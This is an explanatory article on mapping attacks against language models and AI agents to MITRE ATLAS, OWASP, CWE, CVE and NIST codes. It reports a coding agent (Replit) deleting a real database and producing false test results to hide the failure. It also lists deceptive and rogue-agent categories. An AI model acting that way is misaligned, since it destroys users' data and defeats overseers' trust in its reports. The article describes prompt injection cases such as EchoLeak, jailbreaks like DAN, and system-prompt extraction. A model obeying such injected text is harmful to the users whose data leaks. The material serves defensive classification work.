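# Mapping attacks on language models and AI agents to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP identifiers

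## What the catalogues list and what an identifier stands for

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, and the OWASP Top 10 lists are public catalogues of the risks that AI applications run. MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a foundation best known for its list of web application risks. Each catalogue entry has a short code called an identifier. Security teams attach identifiers to attacks, tests, incidents and safeguards so that two organisations can tell whether they mean the same thing. This is called mapping. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy that advises its readers to assess ATLAS, has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality.

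An attacker sends an employee an email that contains hidden instructions. The employee's AI assistant later reads the email while answering a question, follows the instructions and leaks internal data to the attacker.

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security built an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. The attack happened only in a researcher's test. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May and that the public learned of it on 11 June. The attack fits MITRE's definition of indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001. It is also a case of LLM01 in OWASP's list for language model applications and of ASI01 in OWASP's list for agents. The fault in Copilot has its own identifier, CVE-2025-32711. All four identifiers are correct, and they don't conflict because they name different things. AML.T0051.001 names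 a method, LLM01 and ASI01 name two kinds of risk, and CVE-2025-32711 names a fault in one product.

### Models, agents and two kinds of attack

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. In a working product, the prompt usually combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents the software has fetched to help with the answer. The model processes all of this as one stretch of text. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes the weakness to the model treating every instruction as legitimate and often being unable to tell which are malicious.

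A tool is an external function that a language model can call, such as a web search, a mailbox or a program that runs code. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data or memory so that it can take actions. Copilot is an agent by this definition because it can read its user's mail and files, so an attack on it belongs in catalogues of both agent risks and language model risks.

Prompt injection is attacker text that a model follows against the instructions of its application or user. It is direct if the attacker types the text in, and indirect if it arrives in data that the model reads, as it did in the email. A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its safety training or guardrails should withhold.

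Writers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, understandably, since one message can be both. But each also occurs without the other. The email attack injected a prompt but asked for nothing that safety training forbids. Summarising internal documents is Copilot's job, and the harm came from who received the result. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) counts altering a model's weights, the numbers set by training, as a jailbreak, and someone can remove a model's refusals this way without injecting a prompt. Usage also differs for a well-known role-play prompt called DAN, which Reddy and Gujral give as an example of prompt injection and MITRE cites under LLM Jailbreak, AML.T0054. A mapper who relies on the label in a write-up, without checking what the attacker did against the catalogue's definition, will carry such differences into the mapping.

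### The kinds of thing that have codes

| Kind of thing | Catalogue | Example | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker behaviour, in computing generally | ATT&CK | T1566, Phishing | MITRE |
| Attacker behaviour, against AI systems | ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | MITRE |
| Risk in a language model application | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | LLM01, Prompt Injection | OWASP |
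| Risk in an application that uses agents | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | OWASP |
| Software weakness | CWE | CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | MITRE |
| Flaw in a particular product | CVE | CVE-2025-32711, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE Program (Microsoft issued this number) |
| Incident | AI Incident Database | 634, deepfake fraud against Arup | Responsible AI Collaborative |

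ATT&CK is MITRE's general catalogue of what intruders do in computer networks, and defenders had used it for years before language models became a target. ATLAS applies the same structure to attacks on AI systems. The two overlap where an attack on an AI system begins like any other intrusion. For example, the ATLAS entry for phishing, AML.T0052, links to T1566 in ATT&CK, but the entry for prompt injection has no such link.

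An OWASP entry is a risk category, a kind of failure in an application, and may cover many techniques. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, value the language model list for its clarity but note that it isn't meant to classify attackers' tactics and techniques. A developer can therefore learn from LLM01 on a report where the application is weak, but an investigator learns little about how the attacker got in. The same attack can also fall into several categories. Reddy and Gujral break EchoLeak into steps and give each step its own entry from the 2023 edition of the list, among them LLM01 (Prompt Injection) for the email, LLM08 (Excessive Agency) for Copilot's retrieval of it, and LLM06 (Sensitive Information Disclosure) for part of the leak. OWASP's agentic list is coarser. In its launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic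 Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario use EchoLeak as the example of a single category, ASI01, in which an attacker turns an agent away from its proper goal.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one flaw in one product or service, so that vendors, customers and scanning software can refer to it without confusion. Authorised organisations issue the numbers. The issuer is often the vendor itself, as Microsoft was for EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw numbered CVE-2025-32711. An attack technique identifier, by contrast, can apply to flaws in many products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* discusses EchoLeak alongside Shadowleak, in which a crafted email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send out data from a Gmail inbox. Both are indirect prompt injection and could carry AML.T0051.001, but CVE-2025-32711 refers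 only to the Copilot flaw. Organisations can still disagree about the severity of a flaw that has a CVE number. On the industry's ten-point scale, Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists the types of mistake that lead to such flaws. CWE-1427 is the mistake of building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. One weakness can lead to many flaws. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 records that cite CWE-1427.

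The record for the Copilot flaw has a different code, and that code has changed. The copy at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has CWE-77, command injection. The copy at GCVE (2025) has CWE-74, injection of any sort. A change log for *CVE-2025-32711 (2025)* dates the switch from CWE-77 to CWE-74 to 20 February 2026. CWE-1427, the entry written for language models, is a narrower form of CWE-77, which is a narrower form of CWE-74, so the correction moved the record further from CWE-1427.

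There is a case for not mapping the email attack to CWE-1427, odd as that looks. In the entry, MITRE warns that a different weakness may be the right one if the core problem is a jailbreak, or a prompt built from third-party sources that the software should not have trusted, as in indirect prompt injection. The email attack is an indirect prompt injection. The entry also lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term for CWE-1427, so anyone who maps by matching names will choose the code that MITRE advises them to reconsider.

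An incident number refers to an event. Incident 634 in the AI Incident Database is an alleged fraud in which a faked video of a chief financial officer reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE cites it and nine other incidents from the same database in the ATLAS entry for deepfake-assisted phishing. EchoLeak's CVE number records that an attack was possible, not that anyone suffered one. Microsoft knew of no use of the flaw against its customers.

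### Tactics, techniques and sub-techniques

ATT&CK and ATLAS arrange attacker behaviour in levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate purpose at one stage of an attack, such as getting a first foothold (Initial Access) or carrying data out (Exfiltration). A technique is a method that serves a tactic, and a sub-technique is a narrower form of that method. The format of an identifier reflects its level. In ATLAS, AML.TA0010 is the tactic Exfiltration, with "TA" for tactic, and AML.T0051 is the technique LLM Prompt Injection. That technique has three sub-techniques. AML.T0051.000 is direct injection, AML.T0051.001 is indirect injection, and AML.T0051.002, called Triggered, covers injected text that takes effect when triggered by a user's action or an event in the victim's systems.

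One technique can serve several purposes. MITRE describes the jailbreak as a means of Defense Evasion when attackers want to get past a model's guardrails, and of Privilege Escalation when they want to use tools they couldn't otherwise reach. A technique code alone therefore doesn't show why the attacker took that step, so a mapping meant to explain an attack has to include the tactic too.

The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on. The counterparts have the same names but mostly different numbers. Initial Access is AML.TA0004 in ATLAS and TA0001 in ATT&CK, while TA0004 in ATT&CK is Privilege Escalation. Removing the "AML." prefix from AML.TA0004 therefore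 changes Initial Access to Privilege Escalation, and the incorrect entry still looks valid.

### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes another reference that mappers meet, the report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose current edition is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It is chiefly a vocabulary, useful for settling what a word means, with definitions of attacks and defences and a survey of the research behind them. The 2025 edition also introduced an index of codes, in which indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015 and prompt injection is NISTAML.018. Vassilev has said that the index should allow finer reference to attacks and help industry build products that check compliance. Unlike MITRE, NIST groups attacks by the property they violate. NISTAML.015 appears under availability, integrity and privacy, and a reader cannot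 tell from the code alone which of these an attacker damaged, so a label needs the heading as well. One attack can also have several codes. Kiribuchi and colleagues found three for model poisoning (011, 026 and 051) and complain that such overlaps make the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use. NIST has also noted an error on the page where the index begins and has left the correction to a future revision.

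### What a mapper has to decide

The choice of identifier for an attack depends on who will use it. A customer checking whether a product is safe to run needs the CVE number. The team that wrote the faulty software gets more from a CWE or OWASP entry, and analysts watching for the next attempt need an ATLAS identifier. A report for several kinds of reader can include several identifiers, provided that it keeps the types of identifier separate and does not present four labels for one event as four findings.

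Identifiers also differ in their level of detail. AML.T0051 applies to almost any prompt injection, so it conveys little about a particular attack. AML.T0051.001 adds that the text came in through data, which matters to whoever has to block it. Catalogues divide the same kind of attack into different numbers of entries. Kiribuchi and colleagues match their single heading of prompt injection to four ATLAS techniques and six NIST codes. The number of codes is therefore a poor measure of how much an attacker did or how much a test covered.

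The meaning of a code also depends on the release it comes from. OWASP published the third version of its language model list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection is still first. Excessive agency was LLM08 in the 2023 edition and is now third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, so a bare "LLM08" in an old report will mislead a reader who has only the new list. ATLAS does not renumber its entries by rank, but MITRE does add new ones. It added the Triggered sub-technique in November 2025, five months after the disclosure of EchoLeak, so nobody mapping the attack that June could have considered it. A version pin, a note of the release the mapper used, lets later readers check what a code meant and which entries were available.

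ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label, which rises from Feasible through Demonstrated to Realized. The label describes the technique in general and isn't evidence about a particular attack. Even within one family the labels can differ, as with prompt injection, which is Realized as a whole but only Demonstrated in its indirect form. To map a particular attack, the mapper has to rely on logs, an advisory or a researcher's account, and these seldom support every identifier that seems plausible. For example, AML.T0053 covers attackers who make an agent use its tools. Knowing that an assistant had tools isn't enough to add this identifier; the mapper needs a record of the attacker's text causing a tool call.

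## How MITRE ATLAS records and numbers a technique

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and as a machine-readable data file. The website shows the matrix, a chart with tactics as columns and techniques listed under them. The data file is the better reference for mapping because it contains every field of every entry, with the release name at the top. MITRE also publishes the data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, so security tools can load the entries directly.

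The July 2026 release, which MITRE calls 2026.07, has four entries for prompt injection.

| id | Name | Created | Platforms | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051 | LLM Prompt Injection | 25 October 2023 | Generative AI, Agentic AI | Realized |
| AML.T0051.000 | Direct | 25 October 2023 | Generative AI, Agentic AI | Realized |
| AML.T0051.001 | Indirect | 25 October 2023 | Generative AI, Agentic AI | Demonstrated |
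| AML.T0051.002 | Triggered | 4 November 2025 | Agentic AI | Demonstrated |

### The fields of an entry

People cite a technique by its id. Sub-technique numbers start at .000, so AML.T0051.000 is a sub-technique, and dropping the final zeros makes the label refer to the whole family. Techniques aren't always numbered in the order they were created. AML.T0072 (Reverse Shell), for example, has a created date eleven months earlier than AML.T0071's. The numbers run to AML.T0115 but have gaps, such as AML.T0058, so the highest number isn't a count of techniques. Each entry also has a UUID, a 36-character code that software uses to recognise it and that readers can ignore.

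A technique's name is less dependable than its id because MITRE sometimes renames techniques. AML.T0053 was called "LLM Plugin Compromise" until autumn 2025, when MITRE renamed it "AI Agent Tool Invocation", according to the release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Sub-technique names are also incomplete on their own. AML.T0051.001 is named "Indirect", so a report should print the parent technique's name with it.

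The description contains the definition, which is the most important part for mapping. AML.T0051 is defined broadly, as malicious prompts that "cause the LLM to act in unintended ways". MITRE includes misusing the model to generate harmful content under direct injection, so a jailbreak that the attacker types in fits both AML.T0051.000 and AML.T0054. The sub-techniques also overlap, because MITRE defines Indirect by the channel through which the text arrives and Triggered by the action or event that activates it. A malicious email that sits in a mailbox until an employee asks the assistant a question could qualify as both.

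Triggered has a created date of 4 November 2025, but MITRE had already listed it as new in the release notes headed September 2025. The release notes or an archived copy of the file therefore show more reliably than the created date whether an entry was available on a given day.

The modified date is no more informative. All four prompt injection entries have the date 27 May 2026, as do unrelated entries such as phishing and reverse shells. This looks like a bulk edit, so the date isn't evidence that MITRE rewrote the definition of prompt injection that day. The July file has the same date at the top as a copy of the May release from MITRE (2026), 27 May 2026, even though it contains entries modified on 31 July. A reference to a specific version of ATLAS should therefore use the release name rather than this date.

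The platforms field lists the kinds of system a technique applies to. Its four possible values are Predictive AI (models that classify or forecast, such as a malware detector), Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise (ordinary company networks). The field is useful as a first check. For example, the entry for Triggered lists only Agentic AI, so the technique probably doesn't apply to a plain chatbot with no tools, data or memory. The entry for Phishing (AML.T0052) lists only Enterprise, even though its sub-techniques involve language models and deepfakes. In those attacks the attacker uses AI, and the victim may not run any.

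### How a technique gets its tactics

In the July file, MITRE stores a technique's tactics separately from its entry, as relationships between identifiers, so a script must read both parts of the file to match a technique's definition with its tactics. An "achieves" relationship links a technique to a tactic it can serve, and a "specializes" relationship links a sub-technique to its parent. For instance, AML.T0051.001 achieves AML.TA0005 (Execution) and specializes AML.T0051.

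MITRE gives prompt injection (AML.T0051) an "achieves" link to only one tactic, Execution. Its description of the technique also says that a prompt injection can be a means of initial access, can bypass defences and can have effects that last through a session, but the links to the corresponding tactics belong to other techniques. AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, is linked to Initial Access and Persistence, and AML.T0054, the jailbreak, is linked to Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. Even Execution is a slightly awkward fit, since MITRE defines it as running the attacker's code and an injected prompt is usually ordinary language.

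The jailbreak entry has a similar mismatch: its description mentions Command and Control, the tactic for communicating with compromised systems, but the file doesn't link the technique to that tactic. A mapper who works from the descriptions will therefore assign different tactics from one who works from the links. The links are safer for any mapping that others will compare with their own, because software can check them. If the evidence supports a tactic that the technique isn't linked to, the mapper should look for another technique that is linked to it before adding an exception.

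AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation, falls under three tactics. It is Execution when an attacker makes an agent run a command, Privilege Escalation when the attacker uses the agent to reach a tool closed to ordinary users, and Lateral Movement when the attacker uses the agent's connections to get from one application into another. When the technique is used for Privilege Escalation, its full label is AML.T0053 under AML.TA0012.

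Adding all three tactics by default would be wrong, because the links show only what the technique can be used for. Investigators need evidence from the attack to establish how it was used. If they find only that an agent ran one command, Execution is the only tactic they can support. The same applies to test results, because a test in which an agent runs a command does not test the other two uses. The matrix also displays AML.T0053 in three columns, so anyone who totals the techniques across columns counts it three times.

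ATLAS has separate codes for stealing data through a tool. AML.T0085.001, under the tactic Collection, covers collecting data through an agent's tools. AML.T0086, under Exfiltration, covers sending data out through a tool. A mapping that lists only AML.T0053 because a tool was involved will leave out the theft.

ATLAS has two entries for nearly the same act, obtaining a system prompt. AML.T0056, Extract LLM System Prompt, is under Exfiltration, and AML.T0069.002, System Prompt, is under Discovery. They differ in the attacker's purpose, which MITRE describes as stealing valuable intellectual property for the first and learning how to get around the system's guardrails for the second. A log showing only that the model printed its instructions isn't enough to choose between them.

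### What ATLAS takes from ATT&CK

In June 2021, MITRE (2021) imported 14 tactics into ATLAS from version 9 of ATT&CK Enterprise, which covers company networks. Only AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are unique to ATLAS. The shared tactics can differ in meaning between the two because MITRE has rewritten their definitions for AI. For example, Persistence in ATLAS includes leaving behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model.

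The rewriting has left at least one technique under a tactic that fits it poorly. MITRE puts jailbreaks under Defense Evasion, which ATLAS defines as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, but a jailbreak gets past the guardrails of the model the attacker is using.

Where an ATLAS entry has a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE records the counterpart's code and web address in a field called attack-reference. The field doesn't show how closely the two entries match. Several ATLAS entries can also share one ATT&CK counterpart, so an ATT&CK code doesn't always lead back to a single ATLAS code. For example, T1596 is the counterpart of three ATLAS entries: AML.T0000, Search Open Technical Databases, and its sub-techniques for pre-print repositories and technical blogs.

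A missing reference is weak evidence that a technique is specific to AI. The sub-technique of AML.T0000 that covers journals and conference proceedings has no reference, though a journal is as much a technical source as a blog. Reverse Shell has none either, and attackers used reverse shells long before language models. The phishing technique refers to T1566, but its two sub-techniques have no reference. Adding T1566 to a deepfake call is a reasonable judgement, but the record should identify it as the mapper's own.

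The field also doesn't record an ATT&CK version, and ATT&CK changes independently of ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe a split of ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic, yet the July file still links ATLAS's undivided Defense Evasion to TA0005. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October date ATT&CK v20 to 13 October and include new AI-focused techniques in Enterprise. An ATLAS entry that had no ATT&CK reference in July may therefore have a closely related ATT&CK technique by now. Keeping a mapping current includes updating these links.

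### The three maturity levels

MITRE introduced the maturity field in data version 5.0.0, in autumn 2025, so older mappings can't include it. The field records the level of evidence behind a technique:

- **Feasible**: someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: the technique has worked in a red team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
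- **Realized**: a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

The EchoLeak test succeeded against a real commercial product, which supports the Demonstrated label on AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection). Prompt injection as a whole is labeled Realized, as is its direct form.

Some labels are harder to reconcile with the definitions. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) is labeled only Feasible, even though MITRE's entry cites the alleged fraud against Arup and other incidents. One possible reason is that Realized requires an AI-enabled target, and a deepfake call targets a person. On that reading the label is correct, but it would mislead a finance department that took "Feasible" to mean that nobody had tried the technique.

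The line between an attempt and an incident is also unclear. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a decoy that imitated Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own machines. The decoy received 290,887 interactions over 84 days. Most were automated scans, but a few were attempts at prompt injection or at using an agent's tools. The decoy had no language model behind it, so none of these attempts could show that an attack on a model works. The July file lists AML.T0053, the tool technique, as Demonstrated. When strangers on the internet try something like it against a decoy, that goes beyond a laboratory result but falls short of a successful attack, and none of the three definitions clearly covers it.

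These gaps matter because people use the labels to decide what to work on. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, present the website's maturity filter as a way to prioritise threats. A team that filtered the July data for Realized techniques would keep AML.T0051 and its direct form but lose AML.T0053 and indirect injection, the method used against Copilot. The filter is reasonable for deciding what to study first, but not for excluding techniques from a threat assessment, especially at a company whose agents read outside email.

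### Growth of the catalogue

MITRE launched ATLAS with Microsoft in 2020, according to *MITRE updates threat framework to address generative AI, large language model vulnerabilities* (Livesay, 2023). The early catalogue had no entry for prompt injection. In November 2023, MITRE (2023) announced a new focus on generative AI, again with Microsoft. The seven techniques from AML.T0051 to AML.T0057 have a created date of 25 October 2023. Another 13, from AML.T0059 to AML.T0071, have created dates in March 2025. Several of these 13 concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt.

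For v5.0.0, MITRE turned to agents and worked with the security company Zenity on techniques such as poisoning an agent's memory and finding credentials in its configuration. The number of techniques then rose quickly, though MITRE's release notes don't give every figure. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques for v5.1.0 (November 2025). A reference page titled *MITRE ATLAS* gives the same number for v5.4.0 (February 2026).

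| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | MITRE |
| v5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | MITRE |
| v5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | not given | Vectra AI |
| v5.4.0 | February 2026 | 16 | 84 | 56 | *MITRE ATLAS* |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | not given | MITRE, from a third-party copy |

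The two counts of 84 are somewhat suspect. MITRE may have added no techniques that winter, or someone may have attached a later total to the November release. Vectra AI also calls the two tactics specific to ATLAS "ML Model Access" and "ML Attack Staging", while the July file uses "AI" instead of "ML" in both names. A vendor's guide is a convenient introduction to ATLAS but an unreliable source for exact labels.

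Even with that doubt, ATLAS clearly grew faster after September 2025, gaining 35 techniques in eight months compared with 36 in the previous four years. The number of tactics fell from 16 to 15 at some point before v5.0.0 and has since returned to 16. Lateral Movement, the newest tactic in the July file, has a created date of 27 October 2025, so an earlier mapping that used v5.0.0 could not have placed AML.T0053 under it.

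The catalogue grows when people study a kind of system and submit what they find, so its growth does not mean that attackers' methods tripled. Cunningham and Dotter say that a project with 16 outside organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. A coverage percentage is close to meaningless without a release name, because the total number of techniques changes between releases. A test suite that addressed 60 techniques would have covered 91% of v5.0.0 but only 59% of 2026.05.

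### Release names and format 6

Until early 2026 MITRE numbered ATLAS releases in three parts, as in v5.4.0. It now names them by year and month, as in 2026.05 and 2026.07, which suits the monthly schedule that Cunningham and Dotter announced in May. The new names give less information about what changed. MITRE's *Version History* explains that in ATT&CK the first part of the number rises with each main release and the second with small corrections that don't usually add content, so a reader can guess that little changed between v19.0 and v19.1. To find out how much changed between ATLAS 2026.05 and 2026.07, a reader has to compare the files.

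The layout of the file changed at about the same time. A copy of MITRE's documentation in the software index Ecosyste.ms, from 2 April 2026, describes the older layout, in which a list of matrices contained the tactics, techniques and mitigations. In the July file, which uses format 6.0.0, tactics and techniques are at the top level, each under its own identifier. Some field names also changed; for example, "ATT&CK-reference" became "attack-reference". A script written for the old layout may stop with an error, but one that only looks for the old field name could finish normally and wrongly report that no technique has an ATT&CK counterpart.

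The file therefore has two version numbers. Programmers use the format version, 6.0.0, to determine how to read the file. The release name, 2026.07, identifies the definitions and is the one that belongs in a version pin.

The July release may no longer be the newest. Elzer and colleagues, whose decoy ran until 20 September 2026, list 16 ATLAS tactics, 15 of which match the July file in name and order. The other, "AI Attack Adaptation", isn't in the July file and is third in their list, just before Initial Access. Their list omits AI Attack Staging (AML.TA0001), which was thirteenth in July. The most likely explanation is that MITRE renamed and moved this tactic in August or September. The move would make sense because much of the work it covers, such as training a substitute model, can happen before the attacker interacts with the target.

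A research paper is weak authority for a change to MITRE's catalogue, though, and MITRE's own records use only the older name. A page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, was still titled *AI Attack Staging* in April, and the ATLAS file still used that name in July. A mapper who needs this tactic can safely write "AML.TA0001, AI Attack Staging, release 2026.07". Before using the newer name, the mapper should check in the current data file that AML.TA0001 is still the tactic's identifier.

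## How OWASP compiles its LLM and agentic risk lists

An OWASP Top 10 always has ten categories, whereas MITRE can keep adding techniques to ATLAS. OWASP writes these lists to give people who build and run applications a place to start, because they can't work on every risk at once. It began the list for language model applications in 2023 to draw attention to security problems specific to AI (OWASP, 2024). The second edition, which has 2025 in its title, came out in November 2024, and the third came out in August 2026.

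The list has only ten entries, so its categories have to be broad. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide that quotes the new edition at length, describes how OWASP widened them. OWASP put attacks that subvert a model's fine-tuning (the extra training that adapts a finished model) under Data and Model Poisoning instead of giving them their own entry. It also expanded System Prompt Leakage into Hidden Context Exposure, which covers anything the application shows the model but not the user, such as tool definitions and retrieved policy documents. ATLAS uses narrower categories here, including two techniques just for obtaining the system prompt.

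The number in an LLM code ranks the risk relative to the others on the list. Improper Output Handling, which covers software that uses model output without checking it, fell to tenth in 2026 even though OWASP widened its scope. Invicti says it fell because everything above it became more urgent. A finding can be serious even if its risk ranks low. OWASP rates cases of Hidden Context Exposure, eighth on the list, anywhere from informational to critical, so a team that fixed its findings in order of LLM number could leave a critical one until late. Since positions change between editions, the year belongs in the code, as in LLM03:2026.

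### The agentic threat list

OWASP's work on agents began with a longer list of no fixed length. Its Agentic Security Initiative released *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* in February 2025 with 15 threats, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape*. Version 1.1 (OWASP's *Agentic AI*, 2025), released that December, lists 17.

| Code | Threat | What happens | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
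| T1 | Memory Poisoning | An attacker puts false data into what the agent remembers | Memory |
| T2 | Tool Misuse | An attacker gets the agent to abuse tools it has permission to use | Tools |
| T3 | Privilege Compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions | Tools |
| T4 | Resource Overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or services | Tools |
| T5 | Cascading Hallucination Attacks | Plausible falsehoods spread through systems and distort decisions | Memory |
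| T6 | Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's plans or goals | Planning |
| T7 | Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | The agent does something harmful or forbidden in order to reach its objective | Planning |
| T8 | Repudiation & Untraceability | Poor logs leave nobody able to trace what the agent did | Planning |
| T9 | Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | An attacker poses as an agent or a user | Authentication |
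| T10 | Overwhelming Human in the Loop | An attacker swamps the people who review the agent's decisions | People |
| T11 | Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | An attacker gets harmful code to run through an agent that writes or executes code | Tools |
| T12 | Agent Communication Poisoning | An attacker plants false information in messages between agents | Several agents |
| T13 | Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent operates outside normal monitoring | Several agents |
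| T14 | Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | An attacker exploits delegation and trust between agents | Several agents |
| T15 | Human Manipulation | An attacker uses people's trust in an agent to mislead them | People |
| T16 | Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other | Tools |
| T17 | Supply Chain Compromise | A harmful model, library, tool or other component gets into the agent | Tools |

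The last column corresponds to six questions OWASP asks about an agent: whether it plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs people to do its job, and works with other agents. A developer who answers no to a question can skip the threats under it. The codes don't indicate rank. They look a little like ATT&CK's, which also begin with T but have four digits, as in T1566.

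OWASP presents many of these threats as extensions of categories in the 2025 LLM list. Unbounded Consumption, for example, covers attacks that run up an application's computing costs. Resource Overload extends it because an agent can start tasks by itself and set other agents to work. OWASP considers Tool Misuse only partly covered by Excessive Agency, since agents keep memory between sessions and can hand work to one another. Seven of the 17 descriptions don't relate the threat to any LLM category. These include Impersonation (T9) and the overwhelming of human reviewers (T10), so a team that uses only LLM codes has no obvious place to record those two threats.

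Parts of the document are inconsistent. The threat model chapter still says that OWASP added no supply chain threat because the LLM list already has one, but T17, a few pages later, is a supply chain threat. The summary table defines T7 as behaviour that arises without direct malicious input, while a later page includes attackers who exploit prompt injection. The narrower definition is more useful for mapping because it keeps T7 separate from T6. T2 and T6 overlap by design. OWASP mentions agent hijacking under both, meaning that an agent takes in manipulated data and then does something unintended. EchoLeak also fits both.

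### The ten agentic categories

OWASP (2025) announced the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, along with companion materials including a governance guide and a practice application for testers. The definitions and examples below follow the launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues. The pairs in the last column come from comparing the two sets of definitions, not from OWASP, so anyone who uses them in a mapping should record them as a judgement.

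| Code | Category | Definition | Example at launch | Closest threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker turns an agent away from its proper goal, for instance with hidden prompts | EchoLeak | T6 |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool to destructive effect | Amazon Q | T2 |
| ASI03 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials or excess privileges let an agent act far beyond its intended scope | none | T3, T9 |
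| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An agent loads a poisoned component while it is running | GitHub MCP exploit | T17 |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language given to an agent ends in code that an attacker wanted to run | AutoGPT | T11 |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted information changes an agent's behaviour long after the first contact | Gemini memory attack | T1 |
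| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages between agents misdirect them | none | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems and does more damage as it goes | none | T5 |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | none | T10, T15 |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent acts on its own account against its purpose, and may conceal it | Replit | T7, T13 |

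The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The example for ASI04 involved an MCP connection to GitHub, a code-hosting site.

Fourteen of the 17 threats have a reasonably close category. T14, on delegation and trust between agents, could fall under ASI03 or ASI07 depending on what the attacker exploited. T4, on resource exhaustion, and T8, on poor logging, fit none of the ten ASI categories well. The LLM list covers resource exhaustion under Unbounded Consumption, but neither list has a separate category for poor logging. A team that replaces its T codes with ASI codes may therefore stop tracking whether its agents' actions are traceable.

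The T list came first and supplied much of the material for the Top 10. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe version 1.1 of the T list as a minor update to synchronise it with the new Top 10.

The synchronisation didn't extend to the examples. An attacker placed a destructive prompt in the public code repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly shipped the prompt to users, though it failed to run as intended. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the case as an example of ASI02, Tool Misuse, while OWASP's threat list from the same month uses it for T17, Supply Chain Compromise. Both choices are defensible, since T17 fits how the prompt got in and ASI02 fits what it was meant to make the agent do.

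The case of Replit, another coding agent, is harder to reconcile. The agent deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP's launch post lists the case under ASI10, and its threat list puts it under T17. Yet OWASP names unsafe tools and poor separation between testing and live systems among the causes, and mentions no tampering by an outsider. T7 looks like a better fit. A mapper who copies a code from an OWASP example can get a different answer depending on the document, and would do better to start from the definitions.

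The agentic list also doesn't replace the LLM list. According to Invicti, OWASP now separates them by the model's role. The LLM list covers models that serve as a component in an application, and the agentic list covers models that act, which use tools and memory and affect other systems.

### How OWASP makes the agentic list

The lists are written by volunteers, many of whom work for security and technology companies. John Sotiropoulos chaired the agentic Top 10 and Keren Katz co-led it, while individual entries had their own leads. For example, one contributor to OWASP's website signs as co-lead of ASI06. The project also holds open meetings.

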